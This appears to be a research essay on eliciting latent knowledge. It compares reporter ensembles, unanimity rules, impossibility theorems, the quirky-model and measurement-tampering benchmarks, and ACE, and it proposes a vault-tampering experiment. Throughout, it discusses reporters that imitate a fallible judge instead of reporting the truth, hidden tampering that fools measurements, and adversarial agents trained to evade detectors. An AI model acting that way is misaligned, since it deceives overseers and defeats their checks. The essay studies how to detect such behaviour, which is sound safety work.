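An honest answer can still be false, because the predictor can be wrong. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen make a mistake, a referee who repeats their call is honest but wrong.

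If the set contains only a translator and a human simulator, the rule abstains in cases of hidden tampering, the only cases where the two differ, and answers in all others. Adding reporters can only increase the number of abstentions. If the vault runs a plan only when every reporter answers that the diamond will be safe, it runs the same plans as under the any-alarm rule. The proof, however, makes no assumption about whether reporters tend to miss problems or raise false alarms.

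In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied classifiers that may decline to answer, and the trade-off between how often they answer and how often those answers are wrong. If the labels contain no noise and the model class contains the true function, training can produce a classifier that is never wrong when it answers.

Without those assumptions, the guarantee is weaker. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener) shows that a classifier that can abstain can match the best model in its class on the inputs it answers. When label errors are predictable, the best model is the human simulator, so the guarantee doesn't help find a translator.

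They also bound the share of inputs on which the classifier abstains. For *m* labelled examples, the bound is proportional to *Bd*(1/√*m*)^β. Here *B* and β describe how the loss varies among models close to the best one, and *d* measures how quickly the region of disagreement grows as the set expands to include models less like the best one. With β = 1 and the other quantities fixed, four times as many labels halve the bound. But the bound covers only inputs from the same source as the training data. If that source contains no hidden tampering, a classifier that answers almost every question from it could still abstain on every tampered scene, or answer them all wrongly.

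### Unanimity in practice

Khani, Rinard and Liang applied the rule to a program that turns English questions into database queries, in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (2016). They assume that each word always contributes the same terms to the query. Given the queries for "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", the program can work out the query for "area of Ohio" by taking the terms for "cities in Ohio", subtracting those for "cities in Iowa" and adding those for "area of Iowa". The examples don't determine which word contributes which term, but every mapping that fits them gives this result.

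In the linear version of the method, all the mappings agree on an input exactly when it can be made by adding and subtracting multiples of training inputs. Khani and colleagues tested this version on a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, using 600 for training. Every answer it gave was right. It found the correct terms for 70% of the test questions and the complete query for 59%. The best system at the time answered 91.1% correctly, but without a guarantee. Real English doesn't fully satisfy the method's assumptions, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why the method made no errors.

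For the earlier reporter with two features, the linear version of the rule abstains on hidden tampering. The reporter's score is θ₁*s* + θ₂*t*, where *s* (+1 or −1) stands for what the footage shows and *t* for what the predictor represents. Suppose *s*, *t* and the label always match in training. Every reporter with θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 then fits perfectly. Hidden tampering has *s* = +1 and *t* = −1, which no combination of the training inputs can produce. The score there is θ₁ − θ₂, which can be any number even when θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, so reporters that fit the training data equally well disagree.

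Suppose we add one tampered scene that fooled the person labelling it, who answered "yes". To fit this label as well, a reporter must have θ₁ − θ₂ = 1, which leaves only the human simulator, with weights (1, 0). No disagreement remains in the set, yet its answer is wrong in every case of hidden tampering. If the person had correctly answered "no", only the direct translator would have remained.

Khani and colleagues protect against wrong labels by allowing a fixed number of mistakes. The guarantee still holds if the labels contain no more mistakes than that, but more mappings fit the examples, so the program answers fewer questions. In the linear version, any such allowance lets all the weights vary slightly, so the mappings no longer have to give exactly the same numbers and the program never answers.

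Yes-or-no reporters are less fragile, because a small change in the score usually leaves the answer the same. Under the ellipsoid approximation, every reporter in the set gives the same answer to input *x* if the best reporter's score is further from zero than √(2ε · *x*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*x*). In the earlier case, *s* and *t* differ on 5 in 100,000 training questions, all mislabelled, and a tolerance of 0.0001 is just large enough to include the translator. On an ordinary scene with the diamond, the simulator's score is +1, and every reporter in the set scores within about 0.014 of that. On scenes with hidden tampering, the scores can differ from +1 by as much as 2, so the rule abstains.

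It would also abstain with a smaller tolerance. A reporter that puts slightly more than half its weight on *t* answers "no" to hidden tampering. Moving halfway from the simulator to the translator adds a quarter as much loss as moving all the way, so any tolerance above 0.000025 admits such a reporter. It is not a translator, but its answer keeps the set from being unanimously wrong.

Large networks have the opposite problem. If a class of models is flexible enough to change the answer to any one question without changing the others, then on every unlabelled input, some members will disagree. With a tolerance of 50 errors in 100,000, the members don't all agree even on the training questions, since any question can be among the 50. The rule then avoids errors only by never answering. A useful class has to be rich enough to contain a translator but too limited to make arbitrary exceptions,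 and the theory gives no method for finding such a class of deep networks.

### When the developer has only a sample

Khani and colleagues found a way to check whether an infinite set of mappings agrees on an input by comparing just two of them. They choose one mapping inside the set and draw another at random from a small ball around it. If the set disagrees on the input, the mappings that match the first one there form a slice of the ball so thin that a random draw has probability 0 of landing on it. So if the two outputs are identical, the whole set agrees with probability 1.

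This shortcut needs exact numerical outputs. Two neighbouring linear reporters might score 0.98 and 1.01 on hidden tampering, and both would answer "yes". Comparing the scores would reveal the difference, but it would also flag every harmless scene that isn't a combination of training scenes. The proof also requires a convex set, and the set for deep networks isn't convex.

With an ordinary sample of trained reporters, the unanimity proof fails whenever no reporter in the sample is right about the input. If 299 independently trained reporters agree, a dissenter probably appears in fewer than 1% of training runs. Their agreement is evidence about the training procedure, but only weak evidence about the diamond. The proof also works with the human simulator in place of the translator, so if the sample contains a simulator, any unanimous answer must be the one a human would give.

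### Selecting reporters that agree

Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed training reporters on different data or with different random seeds, then selecting those that agree with the rest. ARC replied that this can help only if the collection includes direct translators, and it thought that producing even one would achieve most of what a developer wants from the collection. ARC added that if training tends to produce particular human simulators, selecting for agreement will tend to pick them even when some translators are present.

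Choosing the reporter that agrees best with the others can select a simulator even when simulators are in the minority. Suppose six translators and four identical human simulators assess 1,000 new plans, of which 20 involve hidden tampering. Translation is difficult, so each translator is wrong about a random 1% of plans. Two translators then disagree on about 2% of plans, a translator and a simulator disagree on about 3%, and two simulators never disagree. On average, a translator disagrees with the other nine reporters on 2.4% of plans and a simulator on 2.0%, so a simulator would be selected.

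### Why translation might be the harder solution

ARC's worry that a collection might contain no translators is based on its argument about complexity, which Christiano and colleagues work out for the Game of Life. On this game's grid, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor starts with possible histories of the whole grid, discards those that conflict with its observations, and assigns probabilities to the rest.

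The humans get one count of live cells for each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and explain the changing counts with a short list of objects. One has four cells and stays still, another has five and moves diagonally, and a third has 13 and moves in a straight line. They describe anything more confusing as "active" or "stable".

Suppose each question asks for the probability that a certain object is at a certain place and time. A direct translator looks up the object's cell pattern, finds the predictor's histories that contain the pattern at that place and time, and adds up the probabilities of those histories. A human simulator works out the counts that the humans would see in each history, infers which objects they would believe in, and averages those beliefs over the histories.

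Storing the patterns is easy for objects of 5 or 13 cells, but the humans' familiar objects could be enormous. Suppose that for objects of *n* cells the translator needs *n* bits and the simulator needs 10,000 + 100√*n*. The translator is shorter up to about 26,000 cells, but at a million cells it needs 1,000,000 bits and the simulator 110,000.

The same can happen with running time. The translator has to compare every cell in the pattern with the grid. Christiano and colleagues assume that humans observe a world of larger objects more coarsely, so the work of human inference grows more slowly than the number of cells.

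A developer could train a separate reporter for each kind of question, which would shorten the translator much more than the simulator. This would delay the point at which the simulator becomes simpler than the translator, but Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit on how complicated the definition of even one concept can become. They acknowledge that their physical examples are not especially realistic and that the complexity can't grow forever in a finite world.

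Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalizing running time. The predictor has already inferred what happened, and a translator can reuse the results, while a simulator must also carry out human inference. Training questions that make human inference slow enough could therefore favour the translator. They neither found a dataset of such questions nor ruled one out. One difficulty is that some questions are too hard for either reporter. For example, if the footage shows an encrypted message, the predictor may not have decoded it either.

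Sharing parameters with the predictor could help the simulator. A predictor that forecasts footage of people probably already contains a model of how people behave, which a simulator could reuse.

Training could also produce a mixture of the two reporters. Another proposal in ARC's review starts with a weak predictor, for which translation may be the simplest solution, and adjusts the reporter slightly each time the predictor improves. ARC objects that an improving predictor might add a completely different way of representing the world, such as tracking moving objects as well as cells. Adding a human simulator for the new representation could be simpler than extending the translator. The reporter would then be honest about facts stored in the old representation and imitate humans about the rest. A collection of such reporters would meet the unanimity condition for some inputs, but if they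 all switched to imitation at the same point, they would all be wrong after that point.

### Hiding part of the predictor's state

Giving each reporter a different random part of the predictor's state might produce a translator, because some reporters might receive enough information to translate but not enough to work out what a human would answer. ARC replies that a simulator may need far fewer of the predictor's activations than a translator does. In that case, almost any selection large enough for translation is also large enough for simulation.

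The chance that a reporter can translate but not simulate depends on how many activations each task needs. Suppose translating needs 1,000 particular activations and simulating needs 10 different ones. If each reporter receives each activation with a probability of 99.9%, about 37% of reporters receive everything they need to translate. Only 1% of those lack something they need to simulate, so about one reporter in 270 can translate but not simulate. Changing the 99.9% doesn't noticeably improve these odds.

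Training several hundred reporters might therefore be enough in this example. But if translation needs 100,000 activations, the best odds are about 1 in 27,000. If it needs 1,000 but the predictor stores each of the simulator's ten activations in two places, the best odds are about 1 in 185,000. A reporter might also simulate a human despite the missing information, by guessing it from the rest of the state and answering as a human probably would. ARC also points out that a predictor might not keep a given kind of fact in a fixed place. No fixed selection of activations would then be reliable for translation.

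### Disagreement with no honest reporter

A collection of reporters without translators can still disagree about hidden tampering. ARC's review considers a series of increasingly careful human evaluators, H(1), H(2) and so on, whose judgments eventually become correct. The table gives an invented example with three reporters, each of which imitates one evaluator. The question is "Is the diamond still there?", and the diamond is gone in every case.

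| Hidden tampering | Imitates H(1), a casual viewer | Imitates H(2), a trained guard | Imitates H(3), a guard with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph in front of the lens, with a faint reflection | Yes | No | No |
| Weakness in the camera software that experts could find | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attack using physics that no human knows | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The unanimity rule abstains on the photograph and the software attack, so this collection protects against both. On the third attack, the rule gives a confident wrong answer. A developer who tested the collection on only the first two attacks might conclude that it contained a direct translator, when all of its reporters imitated people of varying thoroughness.

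Some entrants wanted to train a reporter on the first several evaluators in the series and hoped it would generalise to the truth. ARC objects that the reporter might instead learn to imitate a later evaluator, who is more careful than any in the training data but still misses some tampering. Labelling each judgment with its evaluator's place in the series would discourage this, because the reporter would have to reproduce each evaluator's particular mistakes. But the developer would then have to ask for the judgment of an evaluator far beyond those in the data, and the reporter could respond unpredictably.

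### The impossibility theorem

The examples so far depend on assumptions about what training finds easy. Friedl and colleagues prove their more general theorems using causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show what affects what. Some points on the graph stand for facts about the world, one for the AI's answer and one for its reward. In their example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rain and wind and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no record of it and can't base the reward on it directly, so the graph has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

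An evaluator rewards the AI when its answer matches the evaluator's own best guess. In this framework, an agent is a rule for how to behave under every possible change in conditions. It is "robustly capable" on a set of conditions if it behaves optimally under all of them, and honest if it always gives the answer it considers most probable.

The theorem about correct labels covers an evaluator who makes mistakes only outside the training conditions. Under the theorem, training may still produce a simulator if the method is "indifferent" between robustly capable agents, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it might produce any of them.

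The proof involves two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. The evaluator is always right under the training conditions, so the same behaviour is optimal for both goals there. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly under all conditions is therefore robustly capable on the training conditions, and an indifferent training method may produce it. When the evaluator is mistaken, this agent gives the mistaken answer.

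Much of the result comes from assuming indifference, meaning that the training method might produce any capable agent. If one capable agent is a simulator, the method might produce it. The paper's abstract states the conclusion more broadly: no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But the formal theorem doesn't apply to a strategy whose inductive bias reliably favours honest agents.

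The theorem about label errors needs a different proof. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, the AI gets the most reward by repeating them, so every robustly capable agent repeats them. To show that this is dishonest rather than just mistaken, Friedl and colleagues use an earlier result that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned an accurate causal model of its environment. That result holds for almost all environments of a restricted kind, in which the AI makes one decision that doesn't change the facts in question and the best decision depends on the conditions.

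### What the theorem means for ensembles

Training 1,000 reporters and keeping the one that behaves best under the training conditions is also a training strategy. If the whole procedure does not favor some capable agents over others, it may still return a human simulator, and all 1,000 reporters may be simulators. The theorem therefore rules out certainty that the set includes a translator, but it does not give the probability that it does. If each run independently had a one-in-ten chance of producing a translator, the chance of 299 runs all failing would be about 2 in 100 trillion. The theorem is consistent with that case and with one in which no run can produce a translator.

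The theorem doesn't directly cover comparing reporters on unlabelled inputs, because the comparison uses information from outside the training conditions. But conflicting answers don't show which reporter is honest. An erratic reporter can answer "gone" about a safe diamond, just as a translator would about a stolen one. Any rule that chooses a reporter from the answers alone is therefore wrong in one of these cases.

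The unanimity rule avoids this problem because it doesn't choose among the reporters. The theorem also doesn't apply to it, since the theorem concerns agents that answer every question. A developer could therefore have a reliable system that sometimes gives no answer, as long as at least one reporter in the collection is right about each input.

Methods that examine the reporters' internal workings also remain possible. Friedl and colleagues define an agent entirely by its behaviour, so two networks that always act alike count as the same agent, even if they work differently inside. A developer who penalizes complexity or inspects a network's internal activity may be able to favour honest agents, and the training method would then no longer be indifferent. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback during training. Christiano and colleagues had already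 argued informally that a solution would probably need information beyond behaviour, and in 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

The theorem also assumes that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so it doesn't cover the mismatch in concepts that makes translation difficult in the Game of Life. When the concepts match, translation could be the simpler solution, and ordinary training alone might favour it. The theorem doesn't show how often that happens in real networks.

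## Tests on models whose knowledge is known

Experiments are needed to find out how often ordinary training produces an honest reporter. A suitable test bed includes, for each question, the true answer, the answer the predictor represents, and the answer a fallible judge would give. Researchers can then identify a direct translator by its answers to questions the judge gets wrong.

### Language models trained to make mistakes

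Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned 96 "quirky" models on 12 datasets in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). The models answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and follow a faulty rule when the name is Bob. The questions cover topics such as arithmetic, city populations and text sentiment. A model that gives Alice the right answer probably still has the information when it gives Bob a wrong one.

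The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, where a probe can fit the labels by tracking either the truth or what the model is about to output. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two differ. They used AUROC, another name for the AUC, to measure how well true answers were ranked above false ones. The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between Alice's and Bob's contexts, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the training questions. If the model's own answers scored 0.95 for Alice and 0.55 for Bob, these probes would score about 0.91 for Bob, or about 0.85 with the harder test questions.

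A single probe was therefore already close to a translator, so an ensemble could add little. The kind of imitation being tested was also unusual, because a dishonest probe only had to copy the model's upcoming output, whereas a human simulator has to predict what an observer would conclude.

Mallen and colleagues also detected Bob's contexts with an AUROC of 0.95, using a method that flags unusual internal activity. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) suspected that such detectors were partly picking up the names. They rebuilt the datasets with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on hard questions with names not used in the fitting. The extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on nearly every dataset.

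Their best detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. It had access to the unlabelled test examples, and the averages exclude datasets on which fine-tuning failed to produce the quirk. On Llama, the detector did slightly better when Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.81) than when their answers differed (0.77). It was largely responding to an unfamiliar context, whether or not the answer was wrong, and disagreement among reporters could do the same.

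Other successors test whether an auditor can extract a secret from a model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a word without saying it. They recovered the word by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extends this to a public benchmark with three families of secret-keeping models. In these tests the model itself withholds the answer, and there is no judge whose mistakes a reporter could learn to imitate, so the results provide little evidence about human simulators.

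### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides tests closer to the SmartVault. Each example comes with several measurements of an outcome, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault. The measurements are always right in a "trusted" set, but a wider "untrusted" set includes *fake positives*, examples where every measurement is positive even though the outcome is bad. A method gets the inputs and measurements but no true labels for the untrusted set. Its score is its AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones.

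| Dataset | What the model reads | Measurements | Methods that beat the simple baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Python code in which a robber and a protector act on a vault | The vault's shine, hardness and printed contents | Four |
| Generated stories | An AI's plan to reach a profit target | Three checks by an auditor | Three |
| Text properties | A text and rules for rewriting it | Three properties of the rewritten text | Two |
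| Function correctness | A program, its description and test cases | The result of each test | None |

In the diamond dataset, for example, the code might remove the diamond and overwrite the function that prints the vault's contents. The training set has 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted snippets, and 10% of the untrusted ones are fake positives.

Roger and colleagues started from language models that they had trained to predict the measurements. The simple baselines fine-tuned a model either on the trusted examples alone or on the measurements for all examples. The strongest method overall, "probing for evidence of tampering", trains a probe to separate untrusted examples whose measurements conflict from trusted examples, because failed tampering may leave traces like those of successful tampering. A second method trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, and relies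 on fake positives looking stranger than real ones. A third method first removes the direction in the model's activity that best separates positive from negative measurements.

Probing for evidence of tampering scored about 0.95 on the diamonds and 0.86 on the stories. On the stories, probes trained in the obvious way, on trusted examples only, scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake profits above real ones. Retraining such a probe many times might only produce many reporters with the same fault. These stories are therefore at the opposite extreme from the quirky models, where a single probe nearly suffices.

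The strongest method needs several measurements that sometimes conflict. A commenter on the blog post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* objected that robust, redundant measurements are impossible to construct for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. A method that needs only trusted labels and unlabelled examples would apply more widely.

### The one direct test of trained disagreement

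Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, tried such a method on the diamonds and the stories. ACE trains two heads to fit the trusted labels and to disagree on a small share of the untrusted examples. It ranks these by *p*₁(no)*p*₂(yes), the probability that the first head answers "no" and the second "yes". It takes the top *k* and adds to the ordinary training loss

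(λ/*k*) Σ over the top *k* of [−ln *p*₁(no) − ln *p*₂(yes)].

The heads become more confident where they already disagree most, and nothing rewards them for disagreeing elsewhere. The developer sets *k* by choosing a lower bound on how often the two concepts conflict. If this bound is no higher than the true rate, a translator and a simulator together can reach the lowest possible loss.

Tampering in these datasets only makes bad outcomes look good, so Daniels and colleagues trained the heads to disagree in one direction and used the head that answers "no". An earlier note in *Oliver Daniels-Koch's Shortform* sketched a similar rule of training diverse probes and keeping the one that predicts positive measurements less often. Both rules accept warnings of bad outcomes, even though the training was designed to produce such warnings.

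On the diamond dataset, ACE's average score over eight random seeds was within one percentage point of the score from probing for evidence of tampering. On the story dataset, ACE did worse than that method but much better than the simple baselines. DivDis, which pushes two heads towards independent answers, also beat the baselines on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories. Neither method's disagreement loss used the measurements on untrusted examples. Real and fake positives both came from the unfamiliar set, so a head could not score well just by flagging everything unfamiliar.

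This is encouraging evidence that forced disagreement can find something close to a translator. But the assumed lower bound of 10% matched the actual share of fake positives. With ten tampered cases in 1,000, the same setting would select 100 cases, at least 90 of them untampered, and train the heads to disagree on those too. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the bound until the loss on held-out data jumps. On image datasets, this method gave a very strong signal of the true rate for artificial images and a moderate one for photographs, though they chose the cut-off using information about the true rate. They also warn that heads can disagree over unrelated features.

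When they reran probing for evidence of tampering, it scored 0.985 and 0.961, compared with the original 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect the difference comes from random starting weights and data order in training the underlying predictor. If so, the choice of predictor affects scores on the stories more than many choices of method do.

A second study, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), used no labels from the task. It combined probes in larger ensembles, of 128 or 256, in the hope that at least one probe would track the truth. In one test, a probe had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two candidates, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. A probe could therefore track the character's opinion instead of correctness. In another test, a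 probe meant to detect factual accuracy could track a statement's political leaning instead.

Most methods found whichever feature was more prominent in the model, regardless of the question. Ensembles sometimes did better, but only partly made up for the loss in performance. Performance also fell when one kind of training example was rare, as when only 1% of a set of computer scripts were unsafe, and hidden tampering would probably be at least that rare.

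Nobody appears to have published a test of the full proposal, in which researchers sample hundreds of reporters that fit the same judge's labels equally well, count the translators, and check whether disagreement detects hidden tampering. The results from ACE's two heads and the unsupervised probes don't show how often ordinary training would produce a translator.

### An experiment on the full proposal

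The diamond dataset would suit such an experiment because running the code gives the true answer and a program can generate as many examples as needed. The first judge could be a simple rule that answers "safe" whenever all three measurements are positive. The rule is right on every trusted example and wrong on every fake positive.

The researchers would first have to establish what the predictor knows. They could train a probe on true labels, including those for hidden thefts, test it on types of tampering absent from its training data, and keep only the cases it gets right. But a powerful probe might work out the answer from the code itself rather than from anything the predictor had inferred. A control from *Masked by Consensus* (2026) would help check this. That paper compares probes on a model's own activity with probes on another model's, and looks separately at the roughly 20% of examples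 on which the two models' predictions differ. If a probe on a model that had never learned to predict the vault did equally well, the test would not show that the reporter had used the predictor's knowledge.

Ten predictors, three kinds of reporter and ten seeds for each combination would give 300 reporters. The predictors should differ in their pretraining where possible. The reporters could be linear probes, small networks and low-rank adapters, reading from several layers. All the reporters would train on the same judge's labels. The researchers would calibrate the reporters' confidence on separate data, then keep those whose loss on held-out trusted examples is below a ceiling fixed in advance. They should replace rejected runs but still report how many there were. ACE pairs would form a separate group, because their training encourages alarms.

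The test set needs four kinds of case, perhaps 500 of each. All of them have positive measurements, so the judge always answers "safe".

| Test case | Truth | Translator | Simulator | Reporter that flags anything odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar code, no tampering | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Unfamiliar code, no tampering | Safe | Safe | Safe | Gone |
| Tampering, but no theft | Safe | Safe | Safe | Gone |
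| Tampering and theft | Gone | Gone | Safe | Gone |

Roger and colleagues left cases like the third row out of their validation set because they reasoned that detecting either the diamond or the tampering would be enough to remove an AI's incentive to tamper. That is reasonable for their purpose, but without those cases, a reporter that scores high on their benchmark could be either a translator or a tampering detector.

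Tampered code may also be longer than ordinary code. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly warns that disagreement among AI judges may be highest on long or difficult responses, and proposes matched comparison groups. Here the four kinds of case should be similar in length and equally hard for the predictor to forecast. A few snippets in which a random number decides whether the theft happens would show how much the reporters disagree when the predictor can't know the answer.

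### What to measure

The first result would be the share of accepted runs that yield translators. A reporter might count as a translator if it is right on at least 90% of each kind of case in the table. Even if all 300 runs failed to produce a translator, those failures might not be independent. If the outcome depends only on the predictor, the experiment has ten independent trials, and ten failures are compatible with success on up to 26% of predictors. The results should therefore be broken down by predictor and by type of reporter.

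The second measure is how well disagreement ranks thefts above harmless cases. Suppose every reporter makes random mistakes on 1% of cases, and the researchers rank cases by the number of reporters that dissent from the majority. With one translator among 300 reporters, a theft has about four dissenters on average and a harmless case has three, which gives an AUROC of only 0.66. Five translators would raise it to about 0.98. So a share of under 2% could be enough if the simulators' mistakes were independent, but a larger share would be needed if they all made mistakes on the same strange code.

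The researchers should calculate the AUROC separately against each kind of harmless case, because comparing thefts only with familiar code would give a high score to a reporter that flags anything odd. With 500 thefts and 500 harmless cases, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.014, so a difference of 0.05 between two independent tests would be fairly clear.

Even a high AUROC can mean many false alarms when tampering is rare. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 lets a developer catch 75% of thefts while flagging 5% of harmless cases. In 1,000 plans that include ten thefts, the developer would catch seven or eight thefts and get about 50 false alarms. The third measure is therefore the false alarm rate on unfamiliar but harmless code, at a threshold that flags 1% of familiar code. About five alarms in 500 would be excellent, while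 100 would suggest that disagreement mostly reflects how unfamiliar the code is. For the ACE pairs, the researchers should measure disagreement on cases withheld from training, as Ginsberg and colleagues also describe for detecting shifts in data.

The last measure is how much the ensemble improves on a single probe given the same compute and number of verified labels. A developer with enough compute to train 300 reporters could instead train one for longer, make it larger or search over more settings. If the ensemble's developer investigates 16 disputed cases to choose a reporter, the single probe should get 16 verified labels too. Probing for evidence of tampering and scoring only how unfamiliar an input is should also get the same compute and labels.

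### Results for and against

The proposal would be strongly supported if translators appeared on most of the predictors, disagreement ranked thefts well above tampering without theft, and the ensemble outperformed the single probe with equal resources. The researchers could then remove the known translators and recalculate the AUROC. A fall to about 0.5 would show that honest reporters had produced the useful disagreement. If the AUROC barely changed, the signal would have come from differences among the other reporters, and those differences might disappear if the tampering were better hidden.

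If the probe trained on true labels had shown that a suitable reporter exists, but the pool contained no translators, that would be evidence against ordinary sampling. The researchers could then add five such reporters to the pool. If disagreement now ranked the thefts well, the problem would be finding translators, and methods like ACE would be the natural next step. If disagreement still ranked them poorly, finding more translators probably wouldn't help much.

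Two other outcomes would make the ensemble unnecessary. If 90% of runs produced translators, as the quirky-model results suggest might happen on easy tasks, one probe would usually be enough. And if the unfamiliarity score matched the ensemble on every comparison, a developer could use the score instead.

### From planted errors to natural ones

Planted errors are probably easier to detect than natural ones. A quirky model has to give Alice and Bob different answers to the same question, so fine-tuning favors representing the two answers separately inside the model. Natural errors need not involve this separation.

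Some models do seem to separate the two without such training. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to find the correct answer and another to find the answer the model would choose. The first was more accurate than the model's answers, so the model's activity held correct information that its answers did not reflect. But the second probe predicted the model's choice more accurately than the first predicted the correct answer, often above 90%. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found a similar pattern when models judged whether maths problems were solvable. The directions for what a model knew and what it said had low similarity, and what it said was easier to decode in every model.

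These results suggest that a translator can exist for natural errors, but that imitation may be easier for a reporter to learn. They don't show whether training on a judge's labels would produce a translator or an imitator, because the researchers trained the knowledge probes on correct answers to the same sort of question. "Knowledge" here means only that a probe trained this way answers correctly.

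The vault experiment could use a judge whose errors are more natural. Friedl and colleagues point out that an AI can know more than its evaluator either by observing more or by drawing better inferences from the same observations. The current judge, a rule that reads only the measurements, covers the first case. A small language model that reads the same code as the predictor but misses some of the tricks would cover the second, and nobody would have designed its mistakes. If translators were common with the first judge and disappeared with the second, the planted errors would have made the problem too easy.

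A harder version of the test would also change the source of the tampering. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering code themselves and applied no pressure to evade detection. They recommend testing detectors against agents that have an incentive to evade them. In the vault, researchers could train an agent to get plans past the whole ensemble, then measure the AUROC on the thefts it finds. The planted errors are the favourable case, so failure on them would count heavily against the proposal, while success would only justify moving on to the harder tests.
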